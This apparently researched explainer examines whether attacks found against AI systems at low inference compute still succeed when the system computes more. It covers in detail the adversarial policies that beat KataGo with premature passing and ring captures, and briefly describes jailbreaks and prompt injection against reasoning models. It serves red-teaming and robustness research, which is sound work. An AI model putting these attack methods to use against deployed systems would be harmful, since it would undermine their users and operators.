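# Do attacks found at low inference compute still work when the system computes longer?

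## Inference compute, attacks and what transfer means

Inference compute, which many researchers call test-time compute, is the computation that a trained AI system spends on a single move or answer. An operator can usually increase or decrease it without retraining the system. An attack is an input or strategy chosen to make the system fail. People who look for attacks often run the system with little inference compute, while its eventual users may run it with much more. An attack that works at the lower setting may or may not work at the higher one, and two cases from the board game Go had very different results.

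In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called adversaries, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. One adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined eight positions before each move, the adversary in its ordinary form won 15%. Another adversary won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players.

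### How a Go program chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two outputs that matter for play. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. A program can play from the policy alone, which is called playing "without search".

Search adds lookahead. The usual method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are legal moves. The program repeats one operation, the playout. It walks down the tree from the root until it steps outside it, adds the position it has reached as a new node, and has the network evaluate that position. At a position x where it is the program's own turn, the walk goes to the next position c with the highest value of

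V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the value estimates in the part of the tree below c, π(c) is the probability the policy gives to the move leading to c, S counts the nodes in a subtree, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, while the second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has barely examined, and shrinks as S(c) grows. On the opponent's turns the walk subtracts the second term and takes the lowest result, so the search assumes strong replies. After N playouts the program draws its move with probability proportional to S(c)^(1/τ). When τ is small, it almost always chooses the most-explored move.

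A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines in its search tree before each move. Visits are an unusually clean measure of inference compute because the operator sets the number directly, and changing it changes only the amount of lookahead, not the network's weights.

More visits do not improve the network. The search takes its estimates from the same value output, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game and the search uses the true result. This probably explains much of the difference between the two Go attacks. After KataGo passes prematurely, the adversary can end the game with one more pass, so even a tiny tree can contain the real outcome. Capturing the ring of stones takes more moves, and the network typically estimates KataGo's winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

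### How a reasoning model spends tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, describe a reasoning model as one that first writes a chain of reasoning tokens, then an answer that depends on both the prompt and that chain. Each extra token takes more computation, so the length of the chain is a rough measure of inference compute, as the number of visits is in Go. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The reasoning budget is the number of tokens, or the effort level, that the operator allows.

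Attacks on these models are mostly text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its rules forbid. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect it. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped open models resist injections but made little difference to plainly harmful requests, so here too the effect of compute depends on the attack.

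Experimenters who control a model's output directly can set how long it reasons by budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025). To shorten the reasoning, they insert the marker that ends the thinking stage once the chain reaches a chosen length, and the model has to answer with what it has. To lengthen it, they suppress that marker and append "Wait", after which the model carries on and often rechecks its work. On 30 competition mathematics problems, lengthening the reasoning raised the *s1* model's accuracy from 50% to 57%. The gain levelled off after six suppressions, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

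Wu and colleagues used the same method to test attacks at budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. It lets researchers control compute almost as directly as they can with visits, but it is somewhat less realistic. A model cut off at 100 tokens has stopped in the middle of its work, and a model pushed to 16,000 may have finished long before. Most deployed models now stop on their own, so neither case quite matches how they normally run.

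Commercial developers offer effort levels instead. *Effort*, an Anthropic guide current in November 2026, lists five, from low to max. Most of Anthropic's models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. OpenAI's settings run from none to max, though individual models accept only some of them. Google Cloud's *Thinking* lists up to four levels for the Gemini 3 family, with defaults from minimal to high depending on the model.

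None of these levels corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Its current models use adaptive thinking, which means the model determines whether to reason and how deeply. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and at max there is no limit on how deeply it can think. OpenAI's models also spend fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones within a single level. This makes attacks harder to test, because an attack's wording can affect how much computation the model spends on it. A prompt that looks trivial may get very little reasoning even at a high setting.

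Model providers are phasing out explicit token budgets. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a budget of up to 32,768 thinking tokens, but according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget specifies. Anthropic's *Thinking* says the company's newest models reject requests that set a thinking budget. Developers can still set a hard cap on total output, including reasoning, but this is poorly suited to experiments. OpenAI notes that a response can hit the cap before any visible answer appears, and a careless tester would record that empty response as a failed attack.

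The name of a reasoning setting also doesn't fix how much work a model does, either across models or within one. Anthropic says that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid $28.61 for 200 calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning and $7.07 at the default, and agreement with human graders was the same. Google's documentation gives high as that model's default, so the two bills should have matched. Grayzel bought access through OpenRouter, a reseller, which may have handled the settings differently.

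Inference compute also covers more than the length of one chain of thought. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort in its coding tool also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues with a task before checking in with the user. OpenAI sells a "pro" mode that does more work at the same effort level. Muennighoff and colleagues distinguish sequential methods, in which later computation builds on earlier steps, from parallel methods, in which a model makes several independent attempts and then, for example, takes a majority vote. An experiment that varies only the length of the reasoning therefore tests just one of several ways of using more compute. To get comparable results, a tester should record the tokens the model actually used as well as the effort level requested.

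### What transfer measures

Let s(a, c) be the success rate of attack a against a system running at compute level c: the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. In a game this is the adversary's win rate. Take a low level L and a high level H of the same system, with the same trained weights, and let A be the set of attacks that someone has found at L. Transfer from L to H is then the average success of those attacks at H:

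T(L→H) = (1/|A|) · Σ s(a, H), summed over every attack a in A

A transfer of 0.3 is alarming if the attacks succeeded 30% of the time at L but reassuring if they succeeded 95% of the time, so the tester also needs the average of s(a, L), measured on fresh attempts. People keep the attacks that worked, and some of those worked only by luck. The lucky ones will do worse on a second trial even at the same compute, and without the fresh measurement, that drop would look like an effect of compute.

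The average can also hide a dangerous attack. Transfer is 0.2 if four attacks each succeed 20% of the time at H, but also if three never succeed and one succeeds 80% of the time. In the second case, an attacker has one reliable exploit. The first case is also risky if the attacker can retry, because ten independent attempts at 20% each give an 89% chance of at least one success.

The strength of the evidence for transfer also depends on L, the inference compute at which the attack was found. The adversary that exploited KataGo's weakness with rings of stones trained against progressively stronger victims, the last of which used 131,072 visits per move. Its 72% win rate against KataGo at ten million visits shows transfer across a factor of about 76, but it does not show that an attack found against a program without search would still work at ten million visits.

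When people ask whether an attack "still works" at higher compute, they may have any of three questions in mind.

| Question | What the tester does | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fixed attack survive? | Replays attacks found at L, unchanged, against H | T(L→H) |
| Can someone find a new attack at H? | Searches for attacks against H itself | The highest s(a, H) the search reaches |
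| What does that attack cost? | Keeps account of the search and of each use | Computation, money or attempts needed for a given success rate at H |

A fixed attack stays the same after it is found, while an adaptive attack is one that the attacker searches for or adjusts against the exact configuration being tested. A fixed adversary in Go still responds to the victim's moves, but its network and its method of choosing moves don't change.

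The premature-pass attack on KataGo shows that replaying an attack and adapting it to the victim's search can give very different results. The original adversary planned its moves as though KataGo were not searching, and it won 15% of games when KataGo used eight visits. Wang and colleagues then had the adversary simulate KataGo's full search while planning, and with no further training it won 88% at eight visits. A tester who had only replayed the original attack would have concluded that a little search nearly eliminated the vulnerability. Simulating the search multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits. This is manageable at eight visits, but Wang and colleagues found it impractical at thousands.

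A fixed attack that succeeds at H proves that the system is vulnerable there, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because a different or modified attack may still succeed. In the notation above, the best attack possible at H does at least as well as the best member of A, which does at least as well as the average T(L→H). Transfer is thus a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve at H. Only an adaptive test can measure how much more a new search would achieve and how much effort it would take.

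### Why testers use cheap settings

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before others do, and it takes many attempts. Model providers bill reasoning tokens as output, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the reasoning costs 1.5 cents for an attempt that uses 300 reasoning tokens and $1.50 for one that uses 30,000. For an automated search of 10,000 attempts, the reasoning would cost $150 in the first case and $15,000 in the second.

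Time limits these tests just as much. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so a game in which it makes a hundred moves would take over four days. Wang and colleagues played 1,000 games at 4,096 visits but only 50 at ten million, so their estimate at ten million is much less precise. The attack's 72% win rate there has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 83%, compared with about one percentage point either side of 97.3% at 4,096 visits.

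A weak setting can also make it possible to find an attack at all. An adversary that starts from a random network loses almost every game to a strong victim and gets little guidance on how to improve. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary first against early versions of KataGo without search, and moved to stronger opponents as its win rate rose.

Testing a model at low inference compute can, however, amount to testing a substantially different system. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, ran 11 language models at several thinking levels on a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. For several of the models, moving from a low to a high thinking level raised measured ability by about as much as the gap between two distinct frontier models, although the gains shrank towards the top of the range. They also observe that most published results cover each model at a single setting.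 One reason is the amount of compute needed to test more. In *GIM*, each combination of model and thinking level used about 56 million tokens, not counting grading.

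## What theory predicts about failures under more computation

A game program can choose a losing move because it stopped searching too soon or because it evaluated positions incorrectly. More computation lets it search further but doesn't change how it evaluates each position. It can also make the program's choices worse if the search combines its estimates badly.

### Search errors and judgment errors

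A search error is a bad choice that the system would correct if it examined more possibilities. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that at first prefers a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply for the opponent, lowers its estimate of that move and turns to a safer one. Such corrections add up to a large gain in strength. With the same weights, Braun's network reached 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

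A judgment error is a mistake in the network's estimates. If the network overrates a whole family of positions, a longer search only adds more estimates with the same mistake, so their average stays wrong.

The boundary between the two types of error depends on how much computation is available. A search that always reached the end of a board game would need no judgment, because the rules determine the result there. In practice, the end may be too far away to reach. Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022) quotes Jonathan Schaeffer on a game that the checkers program Chinook lost to Marion Tinsley. Chinook searched 20 moves deep and reported an advantage, but it needed to look 60 moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost. Even if the search considered only two moves per turn, 40 more moves would make the tree about a trillion times larger. KataGo's premature pass was far easier to correct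 because the end of the game was one move away.

Language models often have no such end point. A model can test code by running it, but when it assesses whether a request is harmful, it checks its reasoning with the same trained judgment that produced that reasoning.

### A majority vote

A toy model shows how much depends on the quality of each judgment. Suppose a system makes n judgments on a yes-or-no question, where n is odd, and goes with the majority. Each judgment is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The system then fails with probability

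F(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k judgments are wrong.

| Error of a single judgment | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, independent | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| p = 0.6, independent | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 0.3 on average, with a shared blind spot on 10% of inputs | 30% | 17% | 10% |

Extra judgments make the system more accurate when p, the probability that a single judgment is wrong, is below 0.5. When p is above 0.5, the occasional right answers are outvoted, and the system becomes more reliably wrong as judgments are added.

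These results assume that the judgments err independently. If the judgments always agreed, the failure rate would stay at p however many the system made. The last row of the table shows a milder case, in which every judgment is wrong together on 10% of inputs, and each is wrong independently with probability 2/9 on the rest. This keeps the average at 30%. The failure rate is then 0.1 + 0.9 · F(n, 2/9), which never falls below 10%. At five judgments, this system fails almost as often as the fully independent one, and a tester would need tens of thousands of attempts to tell them apart. At 25 judgments, it fails about six times as often as the independent one. A good result from a small increase in compute is therefore weak evidence of how far the improvement will continue.

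Attackers also choose their inputs, so the average error rate may not matter much to them. Suppose p is 0.2 on 90% of inputs and 0.6 on the other 10%. Moving from one judgment to 25 cuts the average failure rate from 24% to about 8.5%, but raises the success rate of an attacker who uses only inputs from the second group from 60% to 85%.

The model fits some uses of inference compute better than others. It fits well when a language model answers one prompt many times and takes a majority vote. Each answer is sampled with fresh randomness, so the answers are independent once the prompt is fixed, and the vote depends on the error rate for that particular prompt. The model fits a single chain of reasoning less well, because later steps build on earlier ones and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Game search isn't a vote either. It looks for the best reply at each turn, so errors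 affect it differently.

### When deeper search gives worse decisions

Minimax is the classic method of game search. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and works backwards, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal each found models in which deeper minimax searches gave worse decisions, contrary to what programmers generally expected. Researchers call this effect lookahead pathology.

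Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reprints the original analysis. Every position in the model is either won or lost for the player to move, and every position has b legal moves. The program's estimates are wrong with a small probability ε, independently of one another. One further level of lookahead then has three possible effects:

- In a lost position, all b moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A mistake about any one of them makes the position look won, so the chance of error is about b · ε.
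- In a position with exactly one winning move, only a mistake about that move matters, and the chance of error is about ε.
- In a position with several winning moves, a single mistake does no harm.

Beal chooses k, the share of lost positions, so that (1 − k)^b = k, where b is the number of legal moves. This keeps k the same at every level. On average over the three cases, each level of lookahead multiplies the error rate by b · k / (1 − k). This factor is 1.24 with two legal moves and 2.82 with 40. With 40 moves, three levels of lookahead raise an error rate of 0.1% to about 2.2%.

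Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the effect in a playable game invented by Judea Pearl. Players take turns discarding half of a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros, and the last remaining square decides the winner. The program estimates how good a position is by counting the ones. Nau considered positions where one of the two moves wins and the other loses. With 15 moves left, a program looking one move ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time, while one looking 13 moves ahead did so only 50.1% of the time, which is close to chance. A program looking 14 moves ahead had enough exact information to choose correctly every time.

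Neither result matched experience with chess and checkers, where programs had improved by searching deeper. Nau suspected the difference came from how closely neighbouring positions resemble each other. In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board have unrelated values, whereas a strong chess position usually leads to other strong ones. To test this, Nau kept the rules and the evaluation but set up the board so that positions reached by similar moves had similar values. The pathology disappeared, and with 14 moves left, accuracy rose from 87.7% when looking one move ahead to 98.1% when looking 12 moves ahead.

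Beal reached the same conclusion by adding clusters of positions with identical values to the earlier model. With 16 legal moves, lookahead became helpful once about 30% of the groups of sibling positions were clusters. In the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, Beal estimated the share at 70% to 80%. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* summarises another explanation, from Pearl, that blunders end some lines of play early and those endings supply reliable values.

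Even in real games, searching deeper can sometimes lead to worse decisions. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports such pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. The effect was strongest when there were many legal moves, neighbouring positions had little in common and the evaluation could take only a few distinct values. Such situations may be rare in ordinary play, but an adversary has a reason to look for them.

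Those results concern minimax, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that its most common version, UCT, can be pathological too. The paper used artificial games with an adjustable "critical rate". In a won position, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and the critical rate is the probability that each other move loses it. At a rate of 1, a won position has only one winning move.

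They proved that, for games with a critical rate of 1, more search eventually makes UCT's decisions worse if its exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of positions searched. The constant controls how widely UCT spreads its visits, and at that level the search examines all moves about equally. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one. UCT rates each move by averaging the results below it, so the moves' ratings converge and the program ends up choosing at random. This happens even if its estimate of every position is exactly right.

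The theorem needs extreme settings, but the experiments found pathology at much lower values of c. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and searched between 10 and 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9 this happened mostly when games had many legal moves and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. Of the chess positions they sampled, 40% to 50% had an estimated critical rate above 0.9, so the condition is plausible. Whether the pathology occurs in real games remains open. KataGo also concentrates its visits on moves that its policy favours, so it explores much less evenly than the theorem requires.

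Reasoning models may have a similar problem. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to test two open models on 60 competition mathematics problems. The better one, DeepSeek-R1-32B, rose from 28.2% accuracy at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. That 0.9-point drop is hard to trust, because with one deterministic answer per problem, as Zhou and colleagues describe, accuracy on 60 problems can only change in steps of about 1.7 percentage points. Their reading of individual cases is more informative. In 54 of 80 cases where a right answer turned into a wrong one, the model had explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it.

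### Short traps that a long search misses

More search may also fail to help because it examines the wrong lines of play. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied search traps in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. A player who makes a bad move falls into a level-k trap if the opponent then has a forced win k moves deep. A minimax search of depth k + 1 always detects the trap because it covers every line to that depth. UCT samples the lines that look promising, so it may miss the one that leads to the forced win.

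These traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined positions from 200 grandmaster games. At move 47, counting each player's moves separately, about 12% of the positions had a move that led into a trap at level 5 or below. They also started UCT inside trapped positions, where the correct value was −1, a certain loss. UCT identified the level-3 trap quickly. At levels 5 and 7, its estimate generally stayed above −0.15 even after it had visited ten times as many positions as minimax needed, though a few runs found the level-7 trap. In the level-5 case, nearly 70% of UCT's effort went to positions deeper than the forced win.

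UCT converges on the correct values if it can search without limit, so missing a trap is a search error. Ten times the computation still barely helped. These tests used an exploration constant of 0.4, which had worked best for chess, whereas Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem requires a constant of about 330 for a search of 100 positions. Traps and pathology therefore affect UCT at very different exploration constants.

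The result depends on the game. Ramanujan and colleagues considered such traps unlikely in Go, where territory across the whole board decides the winner and games rarely end abruptly. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* (Ramanujan and Selman, 2011) found that UCT and minimax both played well in Mancala. The ring attack on KataGo partly resembles a trap because a single capture can decide the game, but it does not quite fit the formal definition because the game continues after the capture.

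KataGo's rule for choosing which moves to explore gives a rough estimate of how much search it takes to find an overlooked reply. Suppose the correct move has policy probability π and at first looks worse than the favourite by Δ. The exploration term for an unvisited move is roughly α · π · √S, where S is the number of visits so far, so the search first tries the move when S reaches about (Δ / (α · π))². Dividing π by ten multiplies the visits required by a hundred. With α = 1 and Δ = 0.2, a move with a probability of 1% is first tried after about 400 visits, and one with a probability of 0.1% after about 40,000. A defence that requires several such moves in a row takes even more visits to find. An attack can therefore still work after a large increase in search if the policy gives the right defence a very low probability.

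### Defining robustness to inference compute

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, proposed a way to measure how much a victim gains from extra computation. Let W(c, a) be the share of games that a victim using compute c wins against adversary a. The victim's inference-compute robustness against a is the rate at which W rises as c increases. Without draws, this is also the rate at which the attack's success falls. The overall measure is the slowest rise against any adversary in the set considered. That set can include adversaries trained against the victim at high compute, so the definition covers new attacks as well as replayed ones.

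Nobody can test every possible adversary, but we can measure how quickly the victim's win rate rises against a copy of itself when the victim's compute grows and the copy's stays fixed. Because the copy is one possible opponent, this rate is an upper limit on the slowest rise across all opponents. If the victim's win rate rises much more slowly against some adversary, extra compute is helping it less against that attack than against ordinary strong play. Tseng and colleagues saw this with their strongest adversaries, while others they trained became less effective as the victim searched more.

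The comparison has to cover the same range of compute, because the gains against a copy also shrink as compute grows. Braun's chess network gained about 470 Elo points when its searches went from 100 to 1,000 per move, 190 from there to 10,000, and 140 from there to 100,000. If those ratings carried over to games between copies of the network, the copy with ten times as many searches would have an expected score of 94% at the first step, 75% at the second, and 69% at the third. These scores are only rough estimates, because Braun measured the ratings against another program, Stockfish.

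A win rate also cannot rise above 100%, so a victim that already wins 98% of its games against an adversary can gain at most two percentage points. A slow rise in that case is not a sign of weakness. Testers should therefore report the win rates as well as their rate of increase.

### What theory leaves to experiment

None of these models gives the error rate on the specific input an attacker has found. Repeated runs on that input at low compute can provide an estimate, which the majority model can use to predict whether more votes will help. That prediction may not hold for longer reasoning or deeper search, where extra computation can change the judgments as well as add more of them.

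Extrapolating from a curve is risky for the same reason. In Pearl's game, accuracy drifted down towards 50% as lookahead increased to 13 moves, then jumped to 100% at 14. A tester who stopped at 13 would have concluded that search was useless. A curve can also turn downward. In some artificial games, UCT decided well after searching 100 positions and worse after searching 10,000.

For reasoning models, the main unknown is whether extra tokens bring in relevant knowledge that a quick answer leaves out. If they do, each judgment is less likely to be wrong, and an attack may stop working. If the model lacks that knowledge, longer reasoning may only repeat the mistake. Researchers have used fixed attacks to test the hypothesis that the outcome depends on how closely the attack resembles the model's training data.

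## Go programs before any defence

The attacks on KataGo come close to a controlled experiment, because the victim's network stayed the same while it went from no search to ten million visits per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the first version of this work, described only the attack that makes KataGo pass too early. Later versions added the cyclic attack, which targets rings of stones, and tested it against KataGo using far more search.

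### Training against a frozen victim

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, which is called self-play. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, a method they call victim-play. The adversary learns only from positions where it is its turn, so it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It can run any position through KataGo's network but cannot see the weights. During a game it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

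The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40, and it started from random weights. To help it learn from its many early losses, it was also trained to predict details such as which player would own each point of the board. For the passing attack, the adversary trained against six KataGo networks of increasing strength, all playing without search. It moved up to the next one when it won more than half its games.

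The adversary also searches, using 600 visits per move during training. To look ahead, it has to predict KataGo's replies, and Wang and colleagues gave it two ways to do so. The first draws each reply from KataGo's policy output, which models KataGo exactly when it plays without search but underestimates its strength when it plays with search. The second takes more compute because it runs KataGo's own search at every point in the adversary's tree where KataGo is to move.

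### The passing attack

Human players usually finish a game of Go by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them. Computer programs often play under stricter rules that leave every stone on the board, so a player must capture the enemy stones inside an area to score it. The passing adversary takes a small corner and leaves weak stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo could easily capture them, but if it passes before doing so, the adversary passes too, the game ends, and KataGo gets no points for the area.

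KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to use. Some people suspected that it was only following human custom, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play.

In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and its winning margin at about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right. A neural network can therefore evaluate these positions accurately if it has trained on them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions look very different from anything in KataGo's self-play.

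A little search by the victim was enough to defeat the attack. At 8 victim visits, full simulation made the attack work again, but giving the adversary more visits did not help. At 16 victim visits, the adversary won only 8% of games even with full simulation, and by 32 the attack no longer worked at all.

The 2022 version had reported a much more durable attack. The adversary won 80% of games at 32 visits with the model that needed less compute and over 99% with full simulation, where its win rate fell below 10% only at 128 visits. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with settings closer to actual matches, the win rate collapsed at about an eighth as many visits. A tester who matches the deployed number of visits but not the other settings can therefore badly misjudge how much search an attack survives.

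Simpler attacks weakened with even less search. Wang and colleagues hand-coded one that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. It won 45% of the games in which KataGo played black without search, and it beat an older KataGo network every time. With four visits, both networks were much harder to beat this way.

They estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman by 128 visits. So in the match-like settings, the passing attack had failed well before KataGo reached superhuman strength.

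Wang and colleagues also patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version, which confirms that KataGo had been losing because it passed too early. However, the patch relies on hand-written knowledge of Go, and it makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which frustrates human opponents.

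### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then reran victim-play against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It builds a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds and captures the ring. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. Until move 189, it could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

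The final adversary trained for 545 million steps, against 34 million for the passing adversary, and used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website from a research organisation where several of the paper's authors worked, confirms that the same trained version, playing with 600 visits, produced the results at every level of search. These are the results against KataGo without the patch:

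| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–83% |

The patch made little difference. Against patched KataGo, the adversary won all 1,048 games without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits.

The fall from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be explained by chance, so search does help KataGo. The further fall to 72% could easily be chance, since it is only five games out of 50. KataGo also divided its search among ten parallel threads at one million visits but 1,024 at ten million. Parallel threads choose positions before the other threads' results are available, so each visit in the larger search may have been worth slightly less.

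Extra search appears to have helped KataGo much less against this adversary than it does in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 834 Elo points in ordinary play when its visits rise fiftyfold, from 1,600 to 80,000. Against the cyclic adversary, raising visits about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million, increased KataGo's win rate from 2.7% to 28%. This is a gain of about 460 Elo points, or somewhere between 350 and 570 given the small number of games. The comparison is rough because the 834-point estimate assumes that each doubling of search adds the same amount.

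The adversary isn't a strong Go player by ordinary standards. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. When Wang and colleagues let the public play it on the online server KGS, it settled at about the level of a weak club player after more than 2,300 games. It also doesn't depend on looking far ahead. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more search did not help.

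The adversary's 82% win rate at one million visits probably also understates what the same network could do. A Go expert reviewed its nine losses and found that it had held a winning position in five of them. It had then made a mistake while modelling KataGo as a player without search. Wang and colleagues returned to those five positions and had the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search. It found the right move in three of them with 100 simulated visits, and in all five with 100,000. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than the million KataGo was using. If the adversary had gone on to win the three games where 100 simulated visits were enough, its win rate would have been 88%.

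### How much search the adversary met in training

Wang and colleagues first trained the cyclic adversary against an early KataGo network without search, then against ten successively stronger ones. They continued training against the latest network while raising its search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, so the final win rates don't measure how well an attack found without search would work.

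Earlier versions of the same adversary are better evidence on that. A Go expert reviewed games sampled at intervals of about a tenth of the training run. At about 220 million steps, the adversary consistently beat the latest KataGo network when KataGo played without search, but won close to 0% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The training curriculum had reached only 256 visits by 498 million steps, so the adversary's opponents in the first 220 million steps could not have used more than that.

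At that stage the adversary used a cruder strategy, attacking large groups that were running out of liberties, the empty points next to a group. A group with no liberties is captured. KataGo could usually save the group, or its most important part, until just before the capture, so a modest search was enough to detect the danger.

By about 270 million steps the adversary was mostly attacking rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. The expert attributes this to KataGo's decisive mistake still coming too close to the capture. Successful attacks against 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the capture. Later in training, the adversary learned to produce rings that took longer to capture, and its win rate at 4,096 visits rose sharply.

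The version from 498 million steps falls in between. When it used the low-compute model of KataGo, it won less often as KataGo searched more, but it won every test game when it simulated KataGo's search in full. The final adversary did so well with the low-compute model that full simulation brought no improvement up to 128 victim visits, the highest level at which Wang and colleagues compared the two.

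Training against weak opponents had thus led the adversary to the right weakness well before it could exploit that weakness against search. A tester who replayed the 270-million-step version at 4,096 visits would have seen it struggle, but dropping the attack then would have been a mistake, because further training against stronger victims raised its win rate to 95.7%.

### Why more search does not repair the mistake

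Extra visits do little against the cyclic attack because the network itself misjudges the ring, often until one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network makes this mistake because it counts the same liberties several times. Information about a group seems to pass through the network from stone to stone, and in a ring it comes back to where it started. If the network does not detect that it has already counted those stones, it counts their liberties again and rates the ring as very safe.

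Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself was responsible. They broke the ring in some positions by changing one or two stones, while leaving the score, the safety of each group and the best next moves almost unchanged. KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. When they made a similar change to a ring that was already broken, the parts of the network that had reacted most strongly to the intact ring no longer stood out. This fits Wu's explanation, but it does not show that the network literally counts liberties twice.

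The decline in the adversary's win rate is weaker evidence than it seems that search improves KataGo's judgment, because other changes could also cause it. As KataGo searches more, the adversary's low-compute model of it becomes less accurate, and KataGo becomes less like the victims the adversary trained against. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

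To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on individual positions. They took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to the 498-million-step adversary. In each game, an expert identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. They then gave KataGo more visits and recorded whether its top choice was a winning move.

| Visits | Positions with a winning move as first choice |
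|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search therefore corrects many of these mistakes, but the adversary adapted. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins over the low-search victim with 25 wins by the fully trained adversary over KataGo at ten million visits. The gap between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself rose from an average of 6.4 moves to 8.4. It was only three moves in six of the low-search games, but at least five in every high-search game.

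Those six short traps were much easier for KataGo to solve than longer ones. It found the right move in five of them with 500,000 visits and in the sixth with 2.5 million.

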